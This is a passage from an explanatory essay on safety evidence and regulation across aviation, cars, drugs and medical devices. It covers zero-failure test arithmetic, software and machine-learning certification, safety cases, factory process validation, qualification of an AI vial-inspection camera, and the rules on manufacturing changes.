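when p is small. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p needs enough miles for a car with that rate to have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives

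n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. It used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost the same as the 2025 rate. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

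A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, and a car ten times safer would still fail about one time in four. If one death occurs, the tester can carry on, but the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a car is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, rather than just no worse, would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

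Less serious crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that a driverless car injures people no more often than human drivers do. But the share of crashes that are severe may be higher or lower for driverless cars, and the injury rate is useful evidence about deaths only if that share is roughly the same as for human drivers. The calculation also assumes that the car does not change during the test, but developers keep altering its software.

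For aviation's target of one in a billion, the formula gives 3 billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years to accumulate that many. The world's airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year, so if each flight lasted about two hours, they would need decades.

The two targets are closer than they seem. At 25 miles per hour, the road death rate is about 270 per billion hours of driving. Aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours applies to each type of failure, so a hundred types would together allow 100 catastrophes in that time. The comparison is loose, since the road figure includes drunk drivers and an airliner can carry hundreds of people. But it suggests that aviation is unusual less for the overall level of safety it demands than for requiring manufacturers to show it for each failure separately and in advance.

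### Why aviation judges how software was written

Engineers can show that hardware meets a one-in-a-billion failure target by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts. Pumps and sensors fail often enough on test benches for their makers to measure these rates. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion. This method does not work for software, because software does not wear out and a second computer running the same program will fail on the same input.

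Direct testing would take too long, so Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA, examined alternatives in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to record how quickly faults appear during debugging and extrapolate the trend, but finding the last and rarest faults would take about as long as direct testing.

The most promising method was to have separate teams write different versions of the same program and let the versions outvote one another. The arithmetic for the two pumps applies only if the versions fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and one failure in a thousand affects both. They will then fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the target allows. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 independently written versions of one program and found that they failed on the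 same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Checking that the versions in an aircraft share as few as one failure in a thousand would take hundreds of millions of hours of testing, which brings back the original problem.

Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can measure whether software is that reliable, though they did not rule out that it could be. Aviation regulators therefore assess how carefully the maker developed the software instead of asking for its failure rate. Under DO-178C, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. At level A, someone other than the developer must do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives.

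The tests also become more thorough with each level. At level C, they must run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. MCAS, for example, was meant to act only if the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. Testing that decision to level A standards takes at least four cases, one with all three conditions met and three that are each missing a different condition.

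Nobody has shown that meeting all 71 objectives produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours, and if Butler and Finelli are right, nobody can. The evidence for the standard is its long record in airliners, along with the plausible view that careful work leaves fewer mistakes. Its main gap is that developers check the program against its requirements, which may themselves be unsafe. MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so more testing of this kind would not have revealed the danger.

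### Drugs: measuring the effect on people

Drug regulators mainly want to know whether a drug works, and they can ask for measurements because testing it on a few hundred or a few thousand patients is usually enough to show this. In phase 1, a drug maker gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and see how the body handles it. Phase 2 usually involves up to a few hundred patients and gives a first indication of whether the drug helps. Phase 3 tests it on several hundred to about 3,000 patients, generally against a placebo or an existing treatment.

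In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or an alternative, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. If the patients taking the drug do better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. By convention, a trial of a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of making it look effective. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, which reduces the chance to about 1 in 1,600, although it may accept one trial with supporting evidence.

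Trials are much weaker at finding rare harm. By the same zero-failure formula, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. A side effect that affects 1 in 10,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of appearing even once in such a trial, and a single case may look like coincidence. Harms that take a long time to appear are even harder to find. For drugs meant for long-term use against illnesses that are not life-threatening, the international guideline ICH E1 (1994) suggests treating about 1,500 people, but only 100 of them for a full year. If none of the 100 has a certain problem during that year, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

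A drug can also make a common illness slightly more common. If a drug raised the risk of a heart attack over the course of a trial from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, a trial with 1,500 patients in each group would record, on average, 15 heart attacks on placebo and 22 or 23 on the drug. Chance could easily produce that difference. If 10 million people then took the drug for the same length of time, it would cause 50,000 extra heart attacks.

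An aircraft maker could not get approval on evidence that left so much room for unknown harm. Drug regulators accept it partly because the benefit to a sick patient may outweigh the risk, and partly because they expect to learn more after the drug goes on sale. Unlike most aviation evidence, drug trials test the product on the people it is meant for, so they can reveal harms that nobody anticipated.

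### Learned software in the cockpit

Aviation's reliance on careful development works less well for software that learns from examples, because nobody writes the rules it follows. An engineer can explain why a line of ordinary code is there, but not why one of a neural network's many numerical weights has a particular value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the usual measures of test coverage also stop being useful. Every input passes through the whole network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage while proving almost nothing.

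The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing guidance before it approves products. It asks for "learning assurance", evidence that the maker has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Makers must show that their training data represent the conditions in which the system will work, keep separate data for testing, and record how they produced each version of the model. They must also estimate how much worse the model may perform on data it has never seen.

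The number of tests again limits that last estimate. If a network that recognises runways makes no mistakes on 30,000 independent images, its error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. That limit applies only to images like the ones in the test, and it is far above one in a billion. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA's initial policy therefore excluded learned components from the two highest levels of criticality and accepted only models that finish learning before use.

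The FAA started with actual products. Its first case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose it because little could go wrong, as the software was at level D and the pilot could ignore the advice. They agreed on what evidence to accept, including test results and descriptions of the training data and the conditions of use. (Cofer works for Collins.) The case gave the FAA practice in judging a neural network, but it is weak evidence of how the agency would judge one that could crash an aircraft.

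On 10 November 2025 the European regulator EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and deals with assurance, human factors and ethics. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had still not replied to them in September. A second proposal is to apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

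In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The paper, which is not yet a rule, extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how far people rely on the system. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) applied this to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool needs qualification if people rely on its output without a full, independent check, but may not need it if somebody does that check. A classifier that replaces factory inspectors would normally need qualification.

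Makers also need an agreed method for meeting these requirements, as DO-178C provides for ordinary software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. *Open Consultation for ED-324* (EUROCAE, 2025) invited public comments on a draft in August 2025. Publication was due at the end of 2025, but SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) later gave a target of June 2026, and it is unclear whether the committee met it. EUROCAE lists supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, for mid-2027.

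### Safety cases for driverless cars

Car regulators have to deal with learned software that fully controls the vehicle, so they can't begin with software that only gives harmless advice. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and a Global Technical Regulation with largely the same content is also open to countries that don't, such as the United States.

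Both are built around a safety case, which must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the American law firm Sidley, gives the most detailed account of the technical regulation, though it was written before the regulation was adopted. The maker first defines the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. It then identifies the hazards, explains how the design deals with them, and supports each claim with simulations, track tests and driving on public roads. A simulation counts only if the maker shows it is realistic enough. Authorities may order audits, demonstrations or further tests.

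The maker must also run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers the product from development until it leaves service, with internal and external audits. Once the cars are on the road, the maker must monitor them and report safety problems. Like DO-178C's objectives, the audits let an authority judge how the maker works as well as what the tests found.

A driverless vehicle's system has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The regulations set no numerical threshold for this. The negotiators relied more on the safety case, audited management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, as one of their chairs explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

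They have a good reason, because no maker could drive hundreds of millions of miles before every release, and a fixed set of tests would invite makers to train their software to pass it. But this leaves much to the assessor's judgement, and the draft guidance for assessors, described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), shows how hard that judgement is. To decide whether a safety case covers enough situations, the European Commission proposed considering the surroundings, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules together, and added that none of these alone could decide the question. It also proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size in tests of how users respond when the system hands back control. Under a more concrete proposal from SAE, if the system helped to cause a collision during testing, the maker would have to find the cause and show that it had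 dealt with it before approval.

A safety case can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been finished the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe, and they wrote the safety case to confirm that belief. An outside assessor who looks for weaknesses can counter this tendency, but the Nimrod's safety case was badly flawed even though it had an independent adviser.

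### The American version

U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) also relies on a safety case, though the maker would keep it. The document would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions of use, the hazard analysis, and the criteria by which the maker judged the system's performance. It would also have to explain how the system detects pedestrians, obeys traffic law and comes to a safe stop.

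The maker would choose those criteria itself. The Secretary of Transportation would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the requirement into a federal safety standard, which would require a separate safety case for each version of the system. States could not ban a system whose maker had developed a safety case. Nobody outside the company would have to accept the safety case before the cars went on sale. Makers would still have to produce more than they must today, and a company that had to write down its reasons would find it harder to claim later that it had not known of a hazard.

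The bill is not law. Representative Bob Latta introduced it on 5 February 2026, and a House subcommittee advanced it five days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). By June, the parties on the full Energy and Commerce Committee had still not agreed, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The committee had passed the companion Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, but without major provisions on automated vehicles. Committee leaders hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to a large transport funding bill.

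That funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, has its own safety case requirement for driverless trucks. Makers would have to show that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. This standard is clearer than the absence of unreasonable risk, but no easier to meet through test driving. The House transport committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May, but the full House had not voted, despite what the title of Peters and colleagues' article suggests. After the November elections, the committee's likely next chair, Rick Larsen, said that the committee would not start again from scratch, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The present transport law had only been extended to 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*).

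The administration has separately begun work on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The UN text does not by itself change American law, and Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt it, although American officials supported it.

### The cost of demanding more

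Gathering more evidence takes time and money, and some products never reach the market as a result. Economists have studied this most closely for drugs. Until 1962, an American drug maker had to give evidence of safety and could sell the drug if the FDA did not object in time. The 1962 amendments to the drug law required drug makers to prove effectiveness as well, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling.

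In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) compared the number of new drugs before and after the change in the law. About 42 new chemical compounds a year reached the American market between 1951 and 1962, compared with about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Using a model of how many new drugs the market would otherwise have produced, he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law. He also found little sign that it had kept out many useless drugs, since doctors seemed to drop those quickly anyway. He estimated the net loss to patients as equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their prescriptions.

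McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) disputed Peltzman's method in the same journal, and his study has several weaknesses. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Counting compounds treats a minor variation on an old drug as equal to a breakthrough. Peltzman also inferred how well drugs worked from how well they sold, and later evidence casts doubt on that inference. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had admitted between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products not effective, and doctors had evidently kept using some of them.

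Comparing countries helps with the problem of timing. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. If Britain shows what would have happened in America without tighter regulation, then that regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug. On that assumption, the effect was real but smaller than Peltzman claimed. The comparison does not settle whether patients lost overall, which depends on how good the missing drugs would have been.

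Later studies looked at how long the FDA takes to review a drug. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees and the FDA aims to decide by set deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, found that approvals clustered in the last weeks before a deadline. The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it in the two months before its deadline as at other times. The confidence interval was wide (1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs were withdrawn. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers made corrections. In a 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

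Hard cases may take longer and so end up near the deadline, which would produce some of the same pattern. The findings are also more about deadlines than speed. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews paid for by the fees had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and lost them at most 56,000 through unsafe drugs. Both results can be true, because a regulator with more staff can work faster without harm and still make worse decisions just before a deadline.

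The argument about delay also applies to driverless cars, if they turn out to be safer than people. Kalra and Groves (2017), also at RAND, modelled the effect of allowing such cars in America once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most scenarios the earlier start saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. But confirming the 10 per cent improvement from deaths alone, before allowing the cars, would take roughly 50 billion miles by the same method that gave 11 billion for a 20 per cent improvement, and only cars already in wide use could drive that far.

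## Qualifying a factory process and the automation that runs it

A factory has to reproduce a safe design correctly thousands or millions of times. Manufacturers must validate the production process wherever checking the units is not enough.

The plainest version of this rule is in ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices. Philips' *External Process Validation and Sampling guideline* explains to suppliers that the standard requires a maker to validate a process if later inspection cannot or does not fully verify the output. Because of the second condition, a Philips supplier can either inspect every unit for a critical characteristic or validate the process and inspect less.

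GHTF's *Process Validation Guidance* (2004), from a group of device regulators and manufacturers, turns the rule into two questions. Can the maker verify the output? If so, would verification alone remove unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost? If either answer is no, the maker validates the process or redesigns the product so that verification becomes practical. The guidance lists wiring harness manufacture as a process that verification may cover. Its list of processes to validate includes sterilisation, heat treatment and aseptic filling (filling containers under sterile conditions).

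Testing a sample of vials reveals little about whether a batch of drugs is sterile. A typical sterility test uses up 20 vials. If one vial in 100 were contaminated, all 20 would still be clean 82 per cent of the time. The usual target for drugs sterilised in their final container is no more than one contaminated unit in a million, which no test of finished vials could confirm.

Drug makers instead rely on the fact that steam kills a roughly constant share of the surviving microbes each minute. If two minutes kill 90 per cent of a hardy spore, 12 minutes will reduce a million spores to about one, and 24 minutes will leave a one-in-a-million chance that any survive. Makers confirm the killing rate with spore samples and temperature probes in the slowest-heating parts of the steriliser, then control time and temperature in every load. If a drug can't withstand the heat, its maker has to fill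 the vials aseptically, and tests the line by filling vials with nutrient broth and checking whether anything grows.

Welding and heat-treating metal pose the same problem. A furnace that runs too cool can leave an aircraft part weak without changing how it looks, and the surest way to measure the part's strength is to break it. An X-ray can reveal pores in a weld, but it can't show how much load the weld will carry.

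### Drugs: three stages

American law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. That makes process validation a legal duty. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides it into three stages: process design, process qualification and continued process verification.

During process design, engineers vary the ingredients and machine settings, usually on a small scale, to learn which variations affect the product. They use the results to set operating limits and decide what to monitor.

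Process qualification starts with the building and equipment. The maker checks that each machine matches its specification and works across its operating range, under realistic loads and through stoppages and restarts. The usual staff then make full-scale batches by the normal procedure. A written protocol sets the tests, sampling plan and success criteria beforehand, and the staff generally take more samples than in routine production. The maker must complete this stage before selling the drug, though the FDA allows rare exceptions, for example to relieve a shortage. After qualification, the maker can sell the batches made for it if they are good.

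The guidance doesn't specify how many batches are enough. Device makers customarily run three, according to Philips, and drug makers have often done the same. Three good batches are weak evidence by themselves, because a process that spoiled half its batches would still produce three good ones in a row one time in eight. Most of the assurance has to come from the samples within each batch and from what the engineers learned during process design.

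Continued verification lasts as long as the maker sells the drug. Staff track measurements from each batch to notice gradual drift. Preferably, someone trained in statistics designs their methods so that they don't overreact to a single odd result.

The maker's own quality unit, a department with authority to reject materials and batches, approves the plans and reports. FDA inspectors can examine them, but the agency does not approve each machine. Problems with process validation remain among the most frequent findings of FDA inspections, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Regulatory Expectations on Lifecyle Approach to Process Validation*. Quality units evidently accept much evidence that the FDA does not, although the findings may also be frequent because inspectors look especially hard at this area.

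### Devices: an international standard becomes American law

Device makers usually divide the work into installation, operational and performance qualification, and many drug makers use the same terms for their equipment. Suppose a machine heat-seals the pouches that keep surgical instruments sterile. Installation qualification shows that engineers have connected and calibrated it correctly. For operational qualification, they run it at the limits of its permitted settings, such as the lowest temperature and the highest speed, and check that the seals still hold. Performance qualification shows that it consistently makes good seals in normal production, with ordinary operators and materials.

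Philips sets numerical targets for its suppliers. If a defect could cause the most serious harm, performance qualification has to show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of units conform. Operational qualification has to show only that 95 per cent conform, because it deliberately uses harsh conditions. When each unit is recorded only as a pass or a fail, the 99 per cent target requires 299 units without a failure, usually spread over three runs. If the supplier can measure the characteristic, 15 units from each run may be enough, because a measurement also shows how close a unit came to failing. The smaller sample depends on the measurements following a bell curve or some other known distribution.

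The validation duty in clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485 became part of American law on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) took effect and incorporated the standard by reference. The old regulation already required process validation, and the FDA regards its requirements as substantially similar to the standard's. The main gain for manufacturers is that they can follow the same standard in several countries.

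The standard also requires makers to validate the software they use in production, in proportion to its risk. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains how to do this, for AI tools as well as ordinary programs. The FDA first published the guidance in September 2025 and reissued it the day after the new regulation took effect.

Under this guidance, software poses a "high process risk" if its failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that makes the device unsafe. One of the FDA's examples is a program that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The process risk is not high if a qualified person checks the materials before use, because that person should catch a wrong delivery, but it is high if the program does the checking too. Software that inspects products with little or no human review is generally high-risk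 for the same reason.

For high-risk software, the FDA suggests more rigorous testing, such as written test cases with expected results. For other software, testers may explore the program without a script. Makers can do less testing if they have later checks that would catch an error. The guidance is not binding and sets no acceptable error rate, so it leaves most of the judgement to makers.

### Cars: the customer decides

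American carmakers don't need a regulator to approve their factory processes, but their suppliers need the customer's approval through the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP). According to Assembly Magazine, a supplier's parts can't enter the carmaker's assembly plant without the customer's signature.

The supplier has to show that it understands the requirements and can meet them consistently at its quoted production rate, according to *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP)* (2006) from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body. The rate matters because a process that works at half speed may fail at full speed.

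A full file has 18 elements, including the design records, a process diagram, an analysis of how the process could fail, a control plan, sample parts and a study of the measuring equipment. The supplier also signs a warrant declaring that the parts meet the requirements. According to Quality-One, a consultancy, there are five levels of submission, and not every submission needs all 18 elements.

For important measurements, the supplier calculates a capability index, Ppk, which compares the variation in the process with the room the design allows:

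Ppk = (distance from the average to the nearest limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

Suppose a robot tightens bolts to an average of 50 newton-metres, the drawing allows 45 to 55, and the standard deviation is 1. The nearest limit is 5 newton-metres from the average, so the index is 5/3, or 1.67. If the results follow a bell curve, fewer than one bolt in a million will fall outside the limits. If the average drifts to 51, the index drops to 1.33 and about 32 bolts in a million will be too tight. Customers usually accept an index above 1.67, want to discuss anything between 1.33 and 1.67, and reject anything lower unless the supplier improves the process or adds inspection.

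An initial study may include only about 100 measurements, too few to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate, so the supplier infers the rate from the shape of the bell curve. This works for gradual variation but not for gross mistakes. A robot that tightens bolts almost perfectly but occasionally skips one can still have an excellent index if no skipped bolts appear in the study.

American and German carmakers now share a reference for such calculations. AIAG's *International Cooperation for Higher Quality* (2026) announced a manual on statistical process control, written with the German industry association VDA and available from July 2026.

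The Production Part Approval Process (PPAP) rests on contracts instead of safety law, but it is still a real check on suppliers. The carmaker can refuse their parts, and it has good reason to be careful because it pays for recalls. But when a carmaker makes parts in its own plant, no outside customer can refuse them.

### Aerospace: inspect the first part, accredit the furnace

An airliner factory makes far fewer units than a car factory, so it often has too few parts for this kind of statistics. Aerospace makers start with first article inspection, under a standard called AS9102. An inspector takes a part from the first production run and checks it against every requirement on the drawing, recording each result separately. The maker repeats the affected checks if it changes the design, the process or the inspection method, or if production stops for two years.

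First article inspection shows that the process can make a good part, but not that it always will, so makers keep inspecting later units. The 737-9 that lost its door plug was a later unit, and the mistake was in work done on that particular aircraft.

Inspecting the first part also can't establish the strength of every later weld or heat-treated component. In 1990, large aerospace companies set up Nadcap, a shared accreditation programme for "special processes" such as welding and heat treatment, so that they would not each have to audit the same suppliers. Specialist auditors watch real jobs and check details such as whether a furnace is the same temperature throughout. Customer representatives then decide whether to accredit the supplier.

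Section 21.137 of the FAA's rules requires the holder of a production certificate to have procedures for controlling its manufacturing processes and suppliers, inspecting and testing its products, and calibrating its inspection and test equipment. The FAA approves this quality system as a whole rather than each weld. The rule sets no capability index or sample size.

The car industry's method has spread to aerospace. SAE's *Requirements for Advanced Product Quality Planning and Production Part Approval Process* (2016) gives aerospace suppliers their own version of PPAP, which applies in addition to the legal requirements.

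### Learned software on the production line

None of these methods was designed for software that learns from examples. The European Union has proposed unusually specific rules for using such software to make drugs. *Annex 22*, a draft released for comment in July 2025, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) prepared the draft with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates.

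The draft covers models that learn from data and perform critical tasks, meaning tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, makers should not use adaptive or probabilistic models, generative AI or large language models for critical tasks. They may use generative AI for noncritical tasks if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

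The restriction on adaptive models follows from how validation works, because if a model keeps learning, the maker soon relies on a version that nobody has tested. The case against all generative models is weaker, because some can run with fixed settings that make their output repeatable. But the PIC/S draft also requires the maker to describe all the common and rare variations in a model's input, which is much easier for pictures of one kind of vial than for free text.

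Many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on risk and intended use, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that the EMA was reassessing the restriction and had arranged a workshop on the draft for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The annex was still a consultation draft in the autumn, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026, updated 19 October). IntuitionLabs sells AI services to drug makers.

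In January 2025, the FDA proposed a more general framework for judging AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, including decisions about manufacturing quality. The framework has seven steps: the maker states the question the model will help answer, defines the model's role, assesses the risk, plans how to show the model is credible, carries out the plan, records the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

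In this framework, risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. One of the FDA's examples is a camera that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The maker also measures the volume in a sample of vials before release, so the decision does not depend on the camera alone. Unlike the European draft, the FDA's proposal does not rule out any type of model in advance.

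Existing rules already apply to AI in factories. In April 2026, an FDA warning letter about drug manufacturing included a section on inappropriate use of AI, according to Scilife, which sells quality-management software.

### Qualifying the camera

Suppose the new camera and classifier in the inspection case have to reject cracked vials. Engineers mix 299 cracked vials with good ones and run them all past the camera at production speed. If the classifier catches all 299, the zero-failure formula gives 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of such vials.

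A classifier that misses one cracked vial in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test, which allows no misses. The engineers could plan a larger test that allows one miss, but they would need 473 cracked vials.

Those vials may be hard to find. If one vial in 1,000 is cracked, the factory has to inspect about 300,000 to collect 299 cracked ones. It could save rejects for months or crack good vials on purpose, but deliberate cracks may be easier to see than natural ones. The PIC/S draft advises against using generative AI to create test data unless the maker can fully justify it.

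The result applies only to the kinds of crack in the sample. The draft annex would require the maker to divide the test data into relevant subgroups, such as types of defect, and test enough examples of each. If there are five types and each has to meet the 1 per cent limit, the maker needs 1,495 defective vials. Photographing each vial five times is no substitute for more vials, because a classifier that misses a crack in one photograph will probably miss it in the others.

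The maker needs a separate limit on how many good vials the classifier may reject, since a classifier that rejected every vial would also catch all 299 cracked ones.

Repeated attempts make a pass less convincing. If engineers tried ten versions that each missed 1 per cent of cracked vials, the chance that at least one passed by luck could be about 40 per cent. They might also learn which test vials the classifier misses and adjust it to catch those. The PIC/S draft would require makers to record how often they use each set of test data. It would also bar people who have seen the data from training the model, or at least require them to work with a colleague who has not seen it.

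A classifier may also score well for the wrong reason. If most of the cracked vials came from one supplier, it might have learned to recognise that supplier's glass rather than cracks. Under the draft, the maker would record which features of the picture influenced each decision, for instance with a heat map, and reviewers would check that those features were relevant. The maker should also consider having the classifier mark a vial "undecided" when its confidence is low, instead of guessing.

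Whether a 1 per cent miss rate is good enough depends on the process the classifier replaces, because the draft annex would require the classifier to do at least as well. The factory therefore has to measure how many cracks its human inspectors miss. If they miss only 0.5 per cent, the classifier has to be tested on 598 cracked vials and catch every one to show that it is no worse.

The number of bad vials that reach patients also depends on how many bad vials the factory makes. If one vial in 1,000 is cracked, a camera that misses 1 per cent of cracked vials lets through ten per million made. If a worn machine raises the share of cracked vials to one in 50, the same camera lets through 200 per million. The factory therefore still needs to control the machines before the camera, even after the camera is qualified.

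### Who would have to accept the result

The first person to accept the 299 catches usually works for the maker or its customer. Industries differ in what a regulator sees and when.

In a drug factory, the quality unit would approve the test plan before the test and the report afterwards. Under the draft annex, an expert in the process would also be responsible for the acceptance criteria. FDA inspectors could examine all of this later. If the camera changed an approved process, the maker might first have to notify the agency or wait for its approval.

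A device maker would also approve its own validation. Because the camera judges products without human review, the FDA would generally consider it high-risk under its guidance and expect correspondingly strong evidence. For a device with premarket approval, the maker would notify the FDA 30 days before a manufacturing change that could affect safety. Makers of devices cleared through 510(k) generally send no such notice for a change confined to the factory.

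In the car industry, a supplier would present the result to the carmaker as part of its evidence that it can measure its parts reliably. The carmaker might ask for far fewer than 299 defective samples. Under the rules that SMP Automotive, a parts maker, gives its own suppliers, a study of a pass-or-fail gauge needs at least 50 parts, checked three times by each of three operators. That makes 450 judgements on only 50 parts, so even if every part were defective and a camera caught them all, its true miss rate could be nearly 6 per cent. Such a study is better at showing whether a gauge gives consistent answers than how often it misses a defect. If the carmaker installed the camera in its own plant, its own managers would decide whether to approve it, and NHTSA would have no say.

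An aircraft maker's quality department would accept the result under its FAA-approved quality system. If the camera could affect inspection or product conformity, the maker would have to notify the FAA in writing immediately, and the agency could review the change. A supplier would also need its customer's agreement if the contract required it, and would repeat the affected parts of the first article inspection because the inspection method had changed. Collecting 299 defective fuselage panels might take an aircraft factory many years, so it would probably have to keep human inspectors alongside the camera for much longer than a vial factory would.

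## Which later changes need new approval

The camera that caught all 299 cracked vials was tested with one version of its software and one kind of glass. If the supplier changes the glass and engineers retrain the classifier, the factory has software that has not passed any test. Repeating every test and review after every change would be safe, but so expensive that makers would stop improving their products. All four industries therefore sort changes by risk, and the maker does the first sorting.

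### Drugs: four categories

American drug makers must tell the FDA about any change to the conditions in an approved application, unless the application already allows for it. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70) sorts these changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. The FDA (2004) issued the rule to carry out a 1997 law.

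| Potential for harm | What the maker files | When it may sell the changed product | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | A supplement that needs prior approval | After the FDA approves it | A new sterilisation method; most changes to the formula, including inactive ingredients |
| Moderate | A 30-day supplement | 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects | For protein drugs, equipment of a different design that leaves the process the same |
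| In a group that the FDA has singled out for faster treatment | An immediate-effect supplement | As soon as the FDA receives it | An extra quality test; a stronger warning on the label |
| Minimal | An entry in the next annual report | At once | A replacement machine of the same design |

For brand-name drugs, the FDA aims to decide on most manufacturing supplements that need prior approval within four months. If the agency disagrees with how a maker classified a change, it can tell the maker during the 30-day waiting period to wait for full approval. If it rejects a supplement after sales have begun, it can order the maker to stop distributing the changed product. The rule makes it easier to add safeguards than to remove them, since a maker may add a test at once but generally needs approval before dropping one.

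Even a change to a drug's inactive ingredients can harm patients. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson changed the stabiliser in Eprex, its anaemia drug, from albumin, a human blood protein, to the synthetic polysorbate 80. European regulators had asked for the change because they feared that blood products could carry prion disease. Some patients then developed antibodies that shut down their own production of red blood cells. Bennett and colleagues (2004), in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, counted 175 such cases among Eprex users between January 1998 and April 2004, and five among users of Epogen, an American version that still contained albumin. Injection under the skin, which was more common with Eprex, may explain part of the difference. Prior approval did not prevent the harm, and the reaction was too rare for an ordinary trial to have revealed it.

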